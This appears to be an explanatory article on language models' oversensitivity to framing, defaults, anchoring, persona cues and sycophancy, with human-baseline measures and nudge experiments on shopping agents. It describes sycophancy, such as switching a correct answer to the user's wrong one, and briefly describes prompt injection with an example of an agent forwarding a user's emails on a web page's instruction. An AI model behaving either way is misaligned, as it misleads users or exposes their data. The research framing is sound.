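# Oversensitivity to framing and persona cues in language models

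## What counts as oversensitivity to framing or persona cues?

Oversensitivity to framing and persona cues is the tendency of large language models to shift their answers too far when someone rewords a question, preselects an option, mentions a number, voices an opinion or gives the model a role to play. A cue is any feature of the prompt or environment that can shift an answer. Psychologists have studied most of these cues in people since the 1970s, and researchers often reuse their experiments to test models. Researchers judge whether a shift goes too far by comparing it with how far the cue moves people or with how far it should move an ideal reasoner. The same behaviour can count as oversensitive by one standard and not by the other.

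### How context shapes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing which token is likely to come next given everything already in its context. In an ordinary chatbot session, the context starts with a system prompt, where the company running the service sets out how the model should behave. The user's message comes next, often with documents from a search tool or results from other software. All of it reaches the model as one sequence of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stresses in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* that nothing inherent separates data from instructions.

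Any part of the context can affect a model's answer, and mostly this is what users want. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes a model's answer to a factual question as depending on both the knowledge stored in its parameters during training and the information in its context. Revising an answer in light of the context is called in-context updating. If a model learned in training that a certain minister holds office, and the user pastes in yesterday's news of the minister's resignation, the answer ought to change. A model that ignored its context could not accept a correction, or even summarise a document. Responding to context is therefore a problem only when the model gives some part of it more weight than it deserves.

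### The main cues and effects

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme "400 people will die", while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

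Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording sets, and each further life saved or lost counts a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people tend to prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, while losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so they tend to prefer the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths.

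A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or changing what the chooser gets from it. One example is preselecting a product on a shopping page. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), software agents that operate a screen chose the target product about half the time without a nudge and 86% to 92% of the time when it was preselected.

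Anchoring occurs when a previously mentioned number shifts a later estimate toward it. A model would show anchoring if it guessed that a building was taller after reading "page 412" than after reading "page 12".

Sycophancy means agreeing with or affirming a user beyond what the facts or good judgment support. For example, a model might correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, then switch to Sydney because the user believes it is Sydney. Researchers measure different things under this name, so a sycophancy rate from one kind of test does not carry over to another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they describe a situation when they ask for advice.

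A persona cue is text that assigns the model a character or role, or tells it who the user or an author is. Examples include "You are a cautious pharmacist" and a line in the user's profile saying that she is a nurse. A question can also contain identity cues about the people it describes. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) found that phrases such as "a woman" or "a Black person" in arithmetic problems amplified certain errors, though the quantities stayed the same.

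### Too strong compared with what?

The human baseline is how far the same cue moves people on the same task. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) uses this baseline to judge AI agents. An earlier preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), uses the word "hypersensitive" because people are already sensitive to nudges. The comparison doesn't require a theory of the right answer, and it suits cases where a model stands in for people, such as simulated surveys.

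Comparing models with people is difficult because human sensitivity to framing varies too. In the 1981 disease problem, the share choosing the certain option differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) found a gap of 16 points, 71% against 55%. Its participants saw both versions, and the figures cover only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, so the two results are not cleanly comparable. Still, a model with a gap of 30 points would appear less sensitive than people by the older figure and nearly twice as sensitive by the newer one.

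The baseline for judging oversensitivity is how far the cue should move an ideal reasoner, given the evidence it carries. For the disease problem, the traditional answer is that the framing should have no effect. Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on two mountains, where changing your viewpoint should not change which mountain you think is taller. Decision theorists call this principle description invariance.

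McKenzie and colleagues dispute how widely the principle holds that equivalent descriptions should get the same response. Speakers do not pick their words at random, so their wording can carry information. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and to describe a strong research team by its successes and a weak one by its failures. A listener who rates the team higher after hearing "30 successes out of 50" than after "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be reasoning well. Experimenters remove this information by assigning the wording at random, but the listener cannot know that. A further argument is that someone whose values do not settle a choice between two options makes no error by picking one under the first description and the other under the second.

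It is less clear how well the information argument justifies the framing effect in the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the argument for risky choices of this kind, where both options come in the same frame. They also report an objection by the psychologist Anton Kühberger, who noted that the certain option is only half described. When he described it in full (200 saved and 400 not saved), the framing effect disappeared. Zero sensitivity to framing therefore seems a secure standard where a question has a correct answer that wording cannot alter, as in arithmetic, but it is more of an assumption for close calls about values.

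Defaults raise the same issue. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, which indicate that people read a default as the policymaker's recommendation. Following the default is sensible if whoever set it knew more than the chooser and had the chooser's interests in mind.

A user's opinion is evidence as well, and here one can calculate how much it should count. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

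P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model puts the chance of a late shipment at 30%, and a user who works at the port says it will be late. Suppose also that such a user would say so in 60% of cases where the shipment is late and in 20% of cases where it is not. Bayes' rule gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. A model that moved from 30% to 56% would be updating correctly, while one that jumped to 90% would be giving the user's statement too much weight. If the user were equally likely to say this whether or not the shipment was late, the model should keep its estimate at 30%. Atwell and colleagues fill in the formula with probabilities that the model itself states, so their test checks whether the model's answers are consistent with one another and doesn't require a record of what actually happened.

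In most real conversations nobody knows these numbers, so Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as an ideal. They leave open how much weight a model should give to something like a user's claimed expertise. But they insist that whether an update was warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turned out to be right. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or accept a baseless assertion that happens to be true.

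A game in the study by Cherep and colleagues shows how the two baselines can give different results. The player chooses among baskets of prizes whose contents are hidden, and spends points to uncover them. In some rounds the game offers one basket as a default, always the one with the most prizes in total. People ended up with the default basket 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini, all since superseded, took it almost every time. These models were oversensitive by the human baseline, but they did not score worse than people. They earned about 180 points a round, against 175 for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude 3 Haiku earned only 148 when there was no default.

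The same models did badly with another nudge, and here both baselines point to oversensitivity. At the start of some rounds, the game suggested a basket that the experimenters had picked at random and uncovered its fullest cell for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time. Every model took it more often, up to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku, and every model earned significantly less than people. GPT-4o matched people at 171 points without a suggestion but fell below 160 with one.

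Even the good result with defaults calls for some caution, because a model that accepted every default, whoever had set it, would have scored just as well in this game. That model would do poorly on a website where the seller preselects the most profitable item. The points measure whether following a cue raised the score under one particular rule for choosing the default, not whether the model had grounds to trust the cue.

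Matching human responses doesn't rule out oversensitivity either. A model that reproduced the 1981 reversal exactly would meet the human baseline, but its choice would still depend on how the same programme was described.

### Brittleness, prompt injection and ordinary instructions

Models also change their answers for reasons that have little to do with any cue's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a model brittle when its answer to a question flips between right and wrong under edits that preserve the question's meaning, such as typos or extra spaces. Their brittleness score is the share of variation in correctness that comes from such flips rather than from differences in question difficulty. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging meaning-preserving change to individual words lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus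 4.5 and about 9.3 points for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning.

Oversensitivity to a cue shifts a model's answers in a direction that someone who knows the cue can predict. A typo can also make a model worse, but it gives no reason to expect one particular answer over another. Shafiei and colleagues tested for predictable shifts by giving six models from 2024 and 2025 simple problems comparing two quantities, with added wording that contained "more", "less" or "equal". For each of these answers, they measured how often a model gave it on problems where it was wrong. Errors moved towards whichever word the prompt contained. The rate of wrong "equal" answers was low under neutral wording, but reached 94% in the worst case when the prompt mentioned equality.

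*Brittlebench* counts added personas and emotional phrases among its harmless edits, so its scores mix some directional effects with noise. Other apparent brittleness comes from the scoring. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning. But in *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and traced much of the reported sensitivity to rigid grading that rejected correct answers if they were worded unexpectedly.

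Prompt injection is a security problem distinct from oversensitivity to framing. According to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and assume that the model will keep the two apart. For example, an agent might read a web page containing the sentence "forward the user's emails to this address" and then forward them. OpenAI describes this failure as following the wrong instruction. A preselected box or gloomy wording contains no instruction, so a model could refuse every injected command and still be easily swayed by such cues.

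Following a legitimate instruction is not a failure, however much it changes the model's output. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, each with a level of authority that determines which takes priority in a conflict. A developer who tells a model to speak as a gruff sea captain has asked for a complete change of tone, but not for mistakes in sums the model otherwise gets right. Persona cues often produce both requested and unrequested changes, and a single measure of how much the answer changed does not separate them.

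### What remains to be settled

The main questions are how large the shifts are, whether they share one cause, and when they matter. Cherep's 2026 paper reports that agents respond to nudges far more than people do, but a result for defaults may not hold for wording, numbers or personas. The cause affects which remedy is appropriate. If deference to users is part of in-context updating, as Shapira and colleagues argue, training it away could also make models worse at accepting corrections. Whether a shift matters depends on the consequences of the answer and on who controls the cue, since a shop that can predict how an agent responds to a preselected box can choose which box to preselect.

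## How is a model's response to a cue measured against a person's?

Comparing a model with people takes four measurements. Researchers ask people a question without the cue and with it, then do the same with the model. The version without the cue is the control condition, and the difference between the two versions is the shift. Dividing the model's shift by the human shift gives a ratio:

steering elasticity = (model with cue − model without cue) ÷ (people with cue − people without cue)

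A value of 1 means the model moves as far as people do, and a value above 1 means it moves further. A negative value means the model and people move in opposite directions. Steering elasticity is a working name for this ratio, not a standard metric.

Researchers use many other measures, under various names. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, catalogue the ways researchers compare models with people. Some check only whether effects have the same direction and statistical significance. Others correlate effect sizes across experiments or compare whole distributions of answers. Studies of particular cues have their own measures, including the anchoring index, moral susceptibility and Compliance Asymmetry.

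A model can do well on one of these metrics and badly on another. If its shift were always three times the human shift, the correlation would be perfect but the elasticity would be 3. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar result from Hewitt and colleagues, who compared model estimates with human effects in 70 survey experiments. The estimates tracked the human effects but overstated them.

A model's answers looking human overall is weak evidence that it responds to a cue as people do. Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The simulated answers' resemblance to real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the effect of the treatment. Picking the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made the estimate of that effect less accurate.

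### A worked example

Suppose an insurance website offers a basic and a premium plan, and the cue is a line calling the premium plan "our most popular choice". (The numbers here are invented.) Without the line, 50% of people choose the premium plan, and with it 60% do. A model choosing on customers' behalf picks the premium plan 50% of the time without the line and 90% with it. The line raised people's rate by 10 percentage points and the model's by 40, so the elasticity is 4.

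Percentage points are easy to read, but a move from 50% to 51% counts the same as a move from 98% to 99%, which is a much larger change in log-odds. An outcome with probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, people moved from 0 to 0.41 and the model from 0 to 2.20, so the elasticity is about 5.4.

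Log-odds are preferable because, under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting estimate, and so adds the same amount to the log-odds. The port worker's warning in the previous section triples the odds of a late shipment whether the starting estimate is 30% or 80%. In the insurance example, people responded as if the line multiplied the odds in favour of the premium plan by 1.5, and the model responded as if it multiplied them by 9.

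### The ceiling problem

Now suppose the premium plan is clearly the better deal. Seeing the line raises the share of people who choose it from 80% to 90%, and raises the model's rate from 98% to 99%. In percentage points, the elasticity is 0.1, so the model looks ten times steadier than people. But the model's rate could rise by at most 2 points, so the ratio could not have exceeded 0.2 even if the line had persuaded it every time.

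In log-odds, people moved by 0.81 and the model by 0.70, an elasticity of about 0.87. A third option is to measure how much of the remaining gap to 100% each closed. Both closed half, so the ratio is exactly 1.

| People | Model | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds | Ratio in share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 50% → 90% | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 80% → 90% | 98% → 99% | 0.1 | 0.87 | 1 |

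Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the problem. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the elasticity can't be calculated for a model that always gives the same answer. Near 0% or 100%, a single answer can also change the conclusion. If the model answered 100 times in each condition, the move from 98% to 99% is a difference of one answer. If the control had been 97% instead of 98%, the elasticity would be about 1.4 and the model would look more sensitive than people. Questions on which both people and the model start near 50% are safer.

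Elasticity is also unstable when the human shift is small. If people move 1 point and the model moves 10, the elasticity is 10, but if the human survey had found a 2-point shift, it would be 5. Studies should therefore report both shifts along with the ratio. The choice of human study matters as well. Dividing by the 2025 result for the disease problem instead of the 1981 result would roughly triple a model's elasticity.

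In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tried to account for different starting points when they tested personas. They listed principles in the system prompt, such as doing a thorough job at work, and then asked the model whether it would make various other statements. They define a model's steering capacity as the distance between its usual behaviour and the most extreme behaviour possible in the chosen direction. Their steerability index is the part of this distance that the prompt removes, divided by the distance between the two opposite extremes. Because the index divides by the whole range rather than the remaining distance, a model that starts near the chosen extreme can still only get a low score. Its steering capacity shows whether a low score could come from a lack of room to move.

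### Steerability as a slope

A before-and-after comparison tests one strength of cue, while the closest formal measure to steering elasticity records the response at several. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between answers that showed a trait and answers that did not. They then added this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activity while it was answering, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

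At each steering strength, they recorded the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer showing the trait, minus its logit for the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these differences across strengths. The difference between two logits equals the log-odds of one answer against the other, so the slope is the change in log-odds per unit of steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses the same definition for six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families.

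Tan and colleagues found that the average effect of a steering vector hid large differences between questions in the two older models they tested. On several datasets, the vector shifted answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of such questions separately from the average effect. Studies of prompt cues should do the same, because an average shift of 10 points could come from half the questions moving up by 40 and the other half moving down by 20.

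A ratio measured at only one steering strength can also mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of steering a model in ordinary chat with the effect when the model worked as an agent with tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the agent effect ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the chat effect, depending on the strength. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 0.84 to 10.05 times. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at one strength and below 1 at another.

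Pinto instead compares the strengths at which steering reaches half its maximum effect. For Gemma-3-12B, that strength was 62% as high in the agent setting as in chat.

Researchers can vary the strength of a prompt cue, at least roughly, by changing its wording. For example, a user could say "it might be B", then "I'm fairly sure it's B", then "I wrote the textbook and it's B". A model might shift toward B much more than people do after the first statement, but about as much as people do after the last. Testing only one of the three would then give a misleading picture of how the model compares with people in general.

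### Overshoot and side effects

If a user asks for a change, the right shift is the one requested, and both the human shift and zero are the wrong yardstick. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and scored the results from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They split the error into two parts:

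- miscalibration = distance missed along the requested direction ÷ distance requested
- orthogonality = distance moved in unrequested directions ÷ total distance moved

Suppose a text scores 0.2 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality. The user wants a difficulty of 0.4 and no change in formality, but the rewrite scores 0.5 and 0.7. It overshot the requested 0.2 increase in difficulty by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. It moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5 by the Pythagorean theorem. Orthogonality is the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance, 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

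Larger models in the study came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects barely decreased, and even the best Llama model had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Texts repeatedly became more formal when the user asked only for text that was harder to read.

Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. When Chang and colleagues trained the 8B model with a reward only for hitting the requested amount, average miscalibration on a simpler test fell from 0.986 to 0.542, while orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.366.

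The miscalibration score counts overshoot and undershoot alike, so a high value doesn't show that a model is oversensitive. Vague words in the prompts, such as "slightly" and "much", may also account for some of the miscalibration. Separating miscalibration from side effects is still useful for persona cues. For the gruff sea captain in the previous section, a test can score the tone against the developer's request and count new arithmetic mistakes as side effects.

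### Controls for a fair comparison

People and models should do the same task, with the same wording, answer options and stakes. Matching the participants is harder, because a hundred model answers come from one system rather than a hundred people. *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* (Wong and Maier) reports pilot results in which giving models varied personas made the variance of their answers 2.4 times larger on average. Standardised effect sizes divide a shift by the standard deviation of the answers, so the same shift looks about 1.5 times bigger when the variance is 2.4 times smaller. However, personas are cues themselves, so it makes sense to report results with and without them.

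Adding a cue makes the prompt longer, and extra text on any subject can change an answer. The control prompt should therefore include neutral text of about the same length as the cue, such as a sentence on the insurer's opening hours. Pinto used a similar check for steering, adding at least five random directions of the same size as the real one.

A model that ignored most of its prompt would seem unaffected by framing. To rule this out, researchers need a positive control, in which they change the evidence and check that the answer changes. In the disease problem, they could cut the number of people saved for certain from 200 to 20. If a model still chose the certain programme just as often, its consistent answers across framings would not be evidence of good judgment.

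Each condition also needs several paraphrases. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested rewordings of a prompt for labelling text. Rearranging the clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. If each condition had only one version, an apparent cue effect of 10 points could easily come from incidental wording. Romanou and colleagues found that harmless edits can change which of two models ranks higher.

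The choice of questions also affects the measurement, since answers to ambiguous questions tend to be less stable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that changing the prompt generally altered a model's labels more on texts where human coders disagreed, although the pattern varied between models.

Finally, the model should answer each version many times. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one. If a cue raises the probability of choosing the premium plan from 49% to 51%, a model at temperature zero could go from never choosing it to always choosing it, while a rise from 55% to 95% would appear to have no effect. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 gave identical answers every time,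 which made it impossible to calculate an effect size, and finds that temperature is one cause of such uniformity.

### Are people brittle too?

Few studies give people and models the same rewordings. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did so with instructions for labelling short texts in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They first tested five open models on about 40 versions of the instructions for each of four tasks, collecting 100 answers per version for every text. Some changes seemed unlikely to affect people, such as typos, synonyms or a different order of labels. Others seemed more likely to, such as a new set of labels, added definitions or a request to respond fast.

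The human part of the study used two tasks, rating offensiveness and identifying emotions, and recruited people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific. Each task had a base version of the instructions and nine rewordings. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

The researchers compared the answers under each rewording with those under the base version using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they separate. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this gap does not necessarily mean that people are more sensitive to rewording. The human figures rest on 10 answers per text, against 100 for the models, and smaller samples differ more from each other by chance.

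The results for individual rewordings suggest that chance explains much of the human figure. For offensiveness, people scored between 0.29 and 0.35 on all nine rewordings, including 0.31 when the only change was a conjunction in the list of labels. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.03 on that change and 0.53 when the labels became more or less fine-grained. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to rewording than models, but still affected by it. In their statistical tests, 8 of the 18 rewordings changed people's answers, and new label sets had strong effects on both people and models.

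They also report that typos and reversed labels affected people less than models, though reversing the labels still changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels changed how people labeled emotions.

The size of the gap remains uncertain. The study did not randomly draw ten answers from each model's hundred, which would have made the two groups comparable. It also chose most of the rewordings for the human test by how much they had changed the models' answers, including the largest and smallest effects, which partly guaranteed that the models' results would be more spread out. All five models are small or old by current standards, and the larger Llama was steadier than the smaller one. Divergence measures how much answers change but not in which direction, so the results concern brittleness in general and can't be used to calculate a steering elasticity for any particular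 cue.

### When the prompt names the experiment

Models' training data includes descriptions of the classic psychology experiments and how people responded. A model that shows the human pattern may be responding to the cue, or it may be reproducing the result it learned from those descriptions.

In August 2026, researchers ran several classic experiments on language models with and without the experiment's name in the prompt. One was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which a participant judges the length of lines after several other people all give the same wrong answer. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the test as a routine task, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models.

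The disease problem gave a similar result. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, so there was almost no framing effect. With the name, the gap between the wordings was 62 points. The gap in the 1981 study was 50 points, so the model's elasticity is either close to 0 or about 1.2, depending on whether the prompt includes the line with the name, which the original participants never saw. The lower figure is doubtful because the model chose the certain option so often that a ceiling effect could hide its sensitivity to the wording.

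Anchoring on unfamiliar quantities appeared whether or not the experiment was named, and the sunk-cost effect (persisting with a failing project because of money already spent) appeared in neither case. The results don't show why the name matters for other effects. The model may recognise the experiment and reproduce the known result, or it may treat the name as an instruction to conform. Giving the wrong experiment's name would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not try it.

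A model may recognise a famous problem from its content even when the name is left out. One check is to rewrite the problem with new material. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to be warm and cooperative, it followed the group in 46% of trials with Asch's lines but in only 4% when they replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols. This drop is consistent with the model recalling the original, though the symbol task was also harder for the Llama models. The framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, by contrast, grew to 79 points in a new scenario, so memory of the disease problem's figures can't explain it.

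A comparison that uses only the textbook version of an experiment can't separate sensitivity to the cue from familiarity with the test. The human result is more reliable when participants haven't seen the problem before, and the same is true of the model's result. Testing both fairly requires giving people and the model the same task, with new content and no mention of the experiment's name.

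## Do AI agents follow defaults and suggestions more than people do?

Many tested models follow defaults and suggestions more than people do, but this depends on the model, how much it reasons and the kind of cue. In 2026, Cherep compared 14 models with people in the basket game described earlier. Older and smaller models often took every default and accepted random suggestions far more often than people did. The strongest reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, mostly did not differ significantly from people.

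### How the game works

Each basket holds several types of prize. The player can see what each type is worth, but not how many of each a basket contains. The values of the types always add up to 30 points and a basket holds five of each type on average, so a basket picked blindly is worth about 150 points. The player can give up 2 points to uncover a cell, which shows how many prizes of one type are in one basket. In an example from the instructions, prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7. A basket with five As and four Bs is worth 143 points, so a player who uncovered three cells before choosing it would end with 137. A skilled player uncovers a cell only when it is likely to change the choice. The best strategy averages about 184 points.

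The models played a text version, and the human results came from an earlier experiment by Frederick Callaway and colleagues with the same prizes and costs. Each model played 300 to 340 rounds per type of nudge under each of three prompts: the instructions alone, the instructions plus a request to reason step by step, and the instructions plus 12 example rounds played by people. Neither addition eliminated the models' excess sensitivity.

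### Defaults, suggestions and discounts

When the game offered no default, people chose the would-be default basket in 51% of rounds. When it offered one, they chose it in 88%. Seven of the 14 models chose the default more often than people did, in 94% to 100% of rounds. Most of these seven were older models, but they included GPT-5 mini, at 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 were among the models that did not differ significantly from people.

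These gaps look small partly because people were already close to the 100% ceiling. A model that started at 51% and took every default would move 49 points, compared with 37 for people, so its steering elasticity could not exceed 1.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo could move further because it started at 34%, and it rose to 99%. Its elasticity is about 1.8 in percentage points and 2.7 in log-odds.

Suggestions leave more room for a difference between models and people. The early suggestions described above pointed to one of six baskets at random and uncovered its fullest cell. People took them 35% of the time in the 2026 analysis, and about as often in the 2025 preprint by Cherep and colleagues. In that preprint, even the least compliant of the eight models took them 62% of the time.

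A randomly suggested basket is the best of the six about 17% of the time, so a player who could see every cell would take it at that rate. People took it twice as often, possibly because of the free cell. The game picked the basket's fullest cell, which makes even an ordinary basket look good, and the instructions didn't mention this. The cell can still be useful when its prizes are valuable. A basket with eight prizes worth 19 points each is likely to be worth about 200 points in total, well above average, but eight prizes worth 1 point each reveal almost nothing about the rest of the basket. A model that takes 99% of suggestions isn't distinguishing between these cases.

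Late suggestions added a sixth basket after the player had made a provisional choice. People took 25% of them, and many models took 42% to 77%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash took only 13% and o3-mini 7%, even though o3-mini took early suggestions more often than people did. A player knows more by the time a late suggestion arrives, and someone who has already found a good basket should rarely swap it for a random one, so the models that took few late suggestions were not necessarily playing worse than people. Cherep nonetheless treats such swings between early and late suggestions as a fault, because timing does not change what the suggested basket is worth. The 25% figure for people is also uncertain, since the preprint used a different statistical model and reported 34%.

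In a third test, the game cut the cost of uncovering one type of prize from 3 points to 1. The researchers call this information highlighting, although it isn't strictly a nudge because it changes the player's costs. When the discounted prize was the most valuable, people looked at it first 94% of the time. When it wasn't, people still looked at it first 57% of the time, and eight models did so 83% to 100% of the time. Some of these first looks were wasteful, since ten prizes worth 1 point each add only 10 points to a basket. Others may have been sensible. If the discounted prize is worth 13 points and the best one 16, paying 1 point to learn about the discounted prize may be better than paying 3 to learn about the best one.

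The 57% and the 83% to 100% are also levels, so they don't show how much behavior changed. The preprint does include rounds without a discount as a baseline, though it pools useful discounts with misleading ones. The discount raised the share of people who looked at the discounted prize first from 58% to 81%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 66% to 93%, an increase only about 1.2 times as large as the human one. Most of the other models stayed below the human rate.

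### Equal scores from different strategies

In the earlier comparison with people, taking every default did not lower a model's score, and it helped weak players most. GPT-4o mini gained over 36 points, from 143 to 179.5, while people gained 14.

The default was good advice. According to the game instructions in the preprint, the "recommended" basket was the one that would pay most if all prizes were worth the same. Suppose basket X contains four A prizes and eight B prizes, and basket Y contains seven A prizes and three B prizes. X is the default because it has more prizes. If each prize is worth 15 points, X pays 180 points and Y pays 150. But if A is worth 28 points and B is worth 2, Y pays 202 and X pays 128.

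Because prize values are visible from the start, a careful player can accept the default when the values are similar and investigate when they are not. People did not clearly do this either. At the start of a round, they were about as likely to accept the default when it was the best basket as when it wasn't.

Some models did very little when given a default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all averaged exactly 179.54 points with the default, as they would if each accepted every default without uncovering a cell. Without it, their averages ranged from 143 to 163, and they searched in different ways. GPT-4o mini often uncovered whole rows or columns, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured cells on the left or along a diagonal.

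Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a human-like score in a different way. Unless the prompt included human examples, it declined the default every time it was asked, then often picked the same basket anyway. It ended up with the default about as often as people did and earned 176 points. Its score alone would not show that it played differently from people or from the models that always accepted the default.

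When the suggestions were random, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 matched people's average of 171 to 174 points. Most models averaged 137 to 166.

A fourth test shows that the stronger models did use the information the game gave them. The game uncovered six cells for free, and the researchers varied how useful those cells were. As the cells became more useful, the average score rose from 163 to 175 for people and from 172 to 180 for GPT-5. GPT-4o mini stayed between 130 and 138, so it gained little from better information despite accepting every default.

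### What resistance costs

The strongest models' results depended on how much they reasoned. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all accepted the default less often than people did. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to look first at a misleading discount at medium effort than at low effort, so more reasoning did not always help.

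Reasoning is expensive because the operator pays for every token the model writes. Cherep estimates that in the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when the game offered a default, possibly because it reasoned about whether to accept. A company that turns reasoning down to save money may therefore make the model easier to nudge.

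### Nudges on a shopping site

The basket game is artificial, and Cherep said in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) that the effect might look different in real-world settings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to ordinary use. Its software, ABxLab, edits web pages before an agent sees them. Agents built on 17 models had two product pages open and had to put "the best product" in the shopping cart. In some trials, ABxLab added a line to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made it a top pick. Thirty people made a total of 1,500 choices between the same 50 pairs of products.

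On average, a nudge raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. Among the models, the effect ranged from −4 points for GPT-4o mini to 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, about 3.8 times the human effect. Nine of the 17 models had a smaller nudge effect than people did, although the paper describes agents as more susceptible than people on every dimension measured. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people.

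The nudge had less effect on many of these models because their choices depended so heavily on customer ratings. A higher rating made o3 78 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with a statistically insignificant 5 points for people. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the nudge's effect rose from 8 to 48 points for o3, from 13 to 53 for GPT-5, and from 31 to 62 for GPT-4o.

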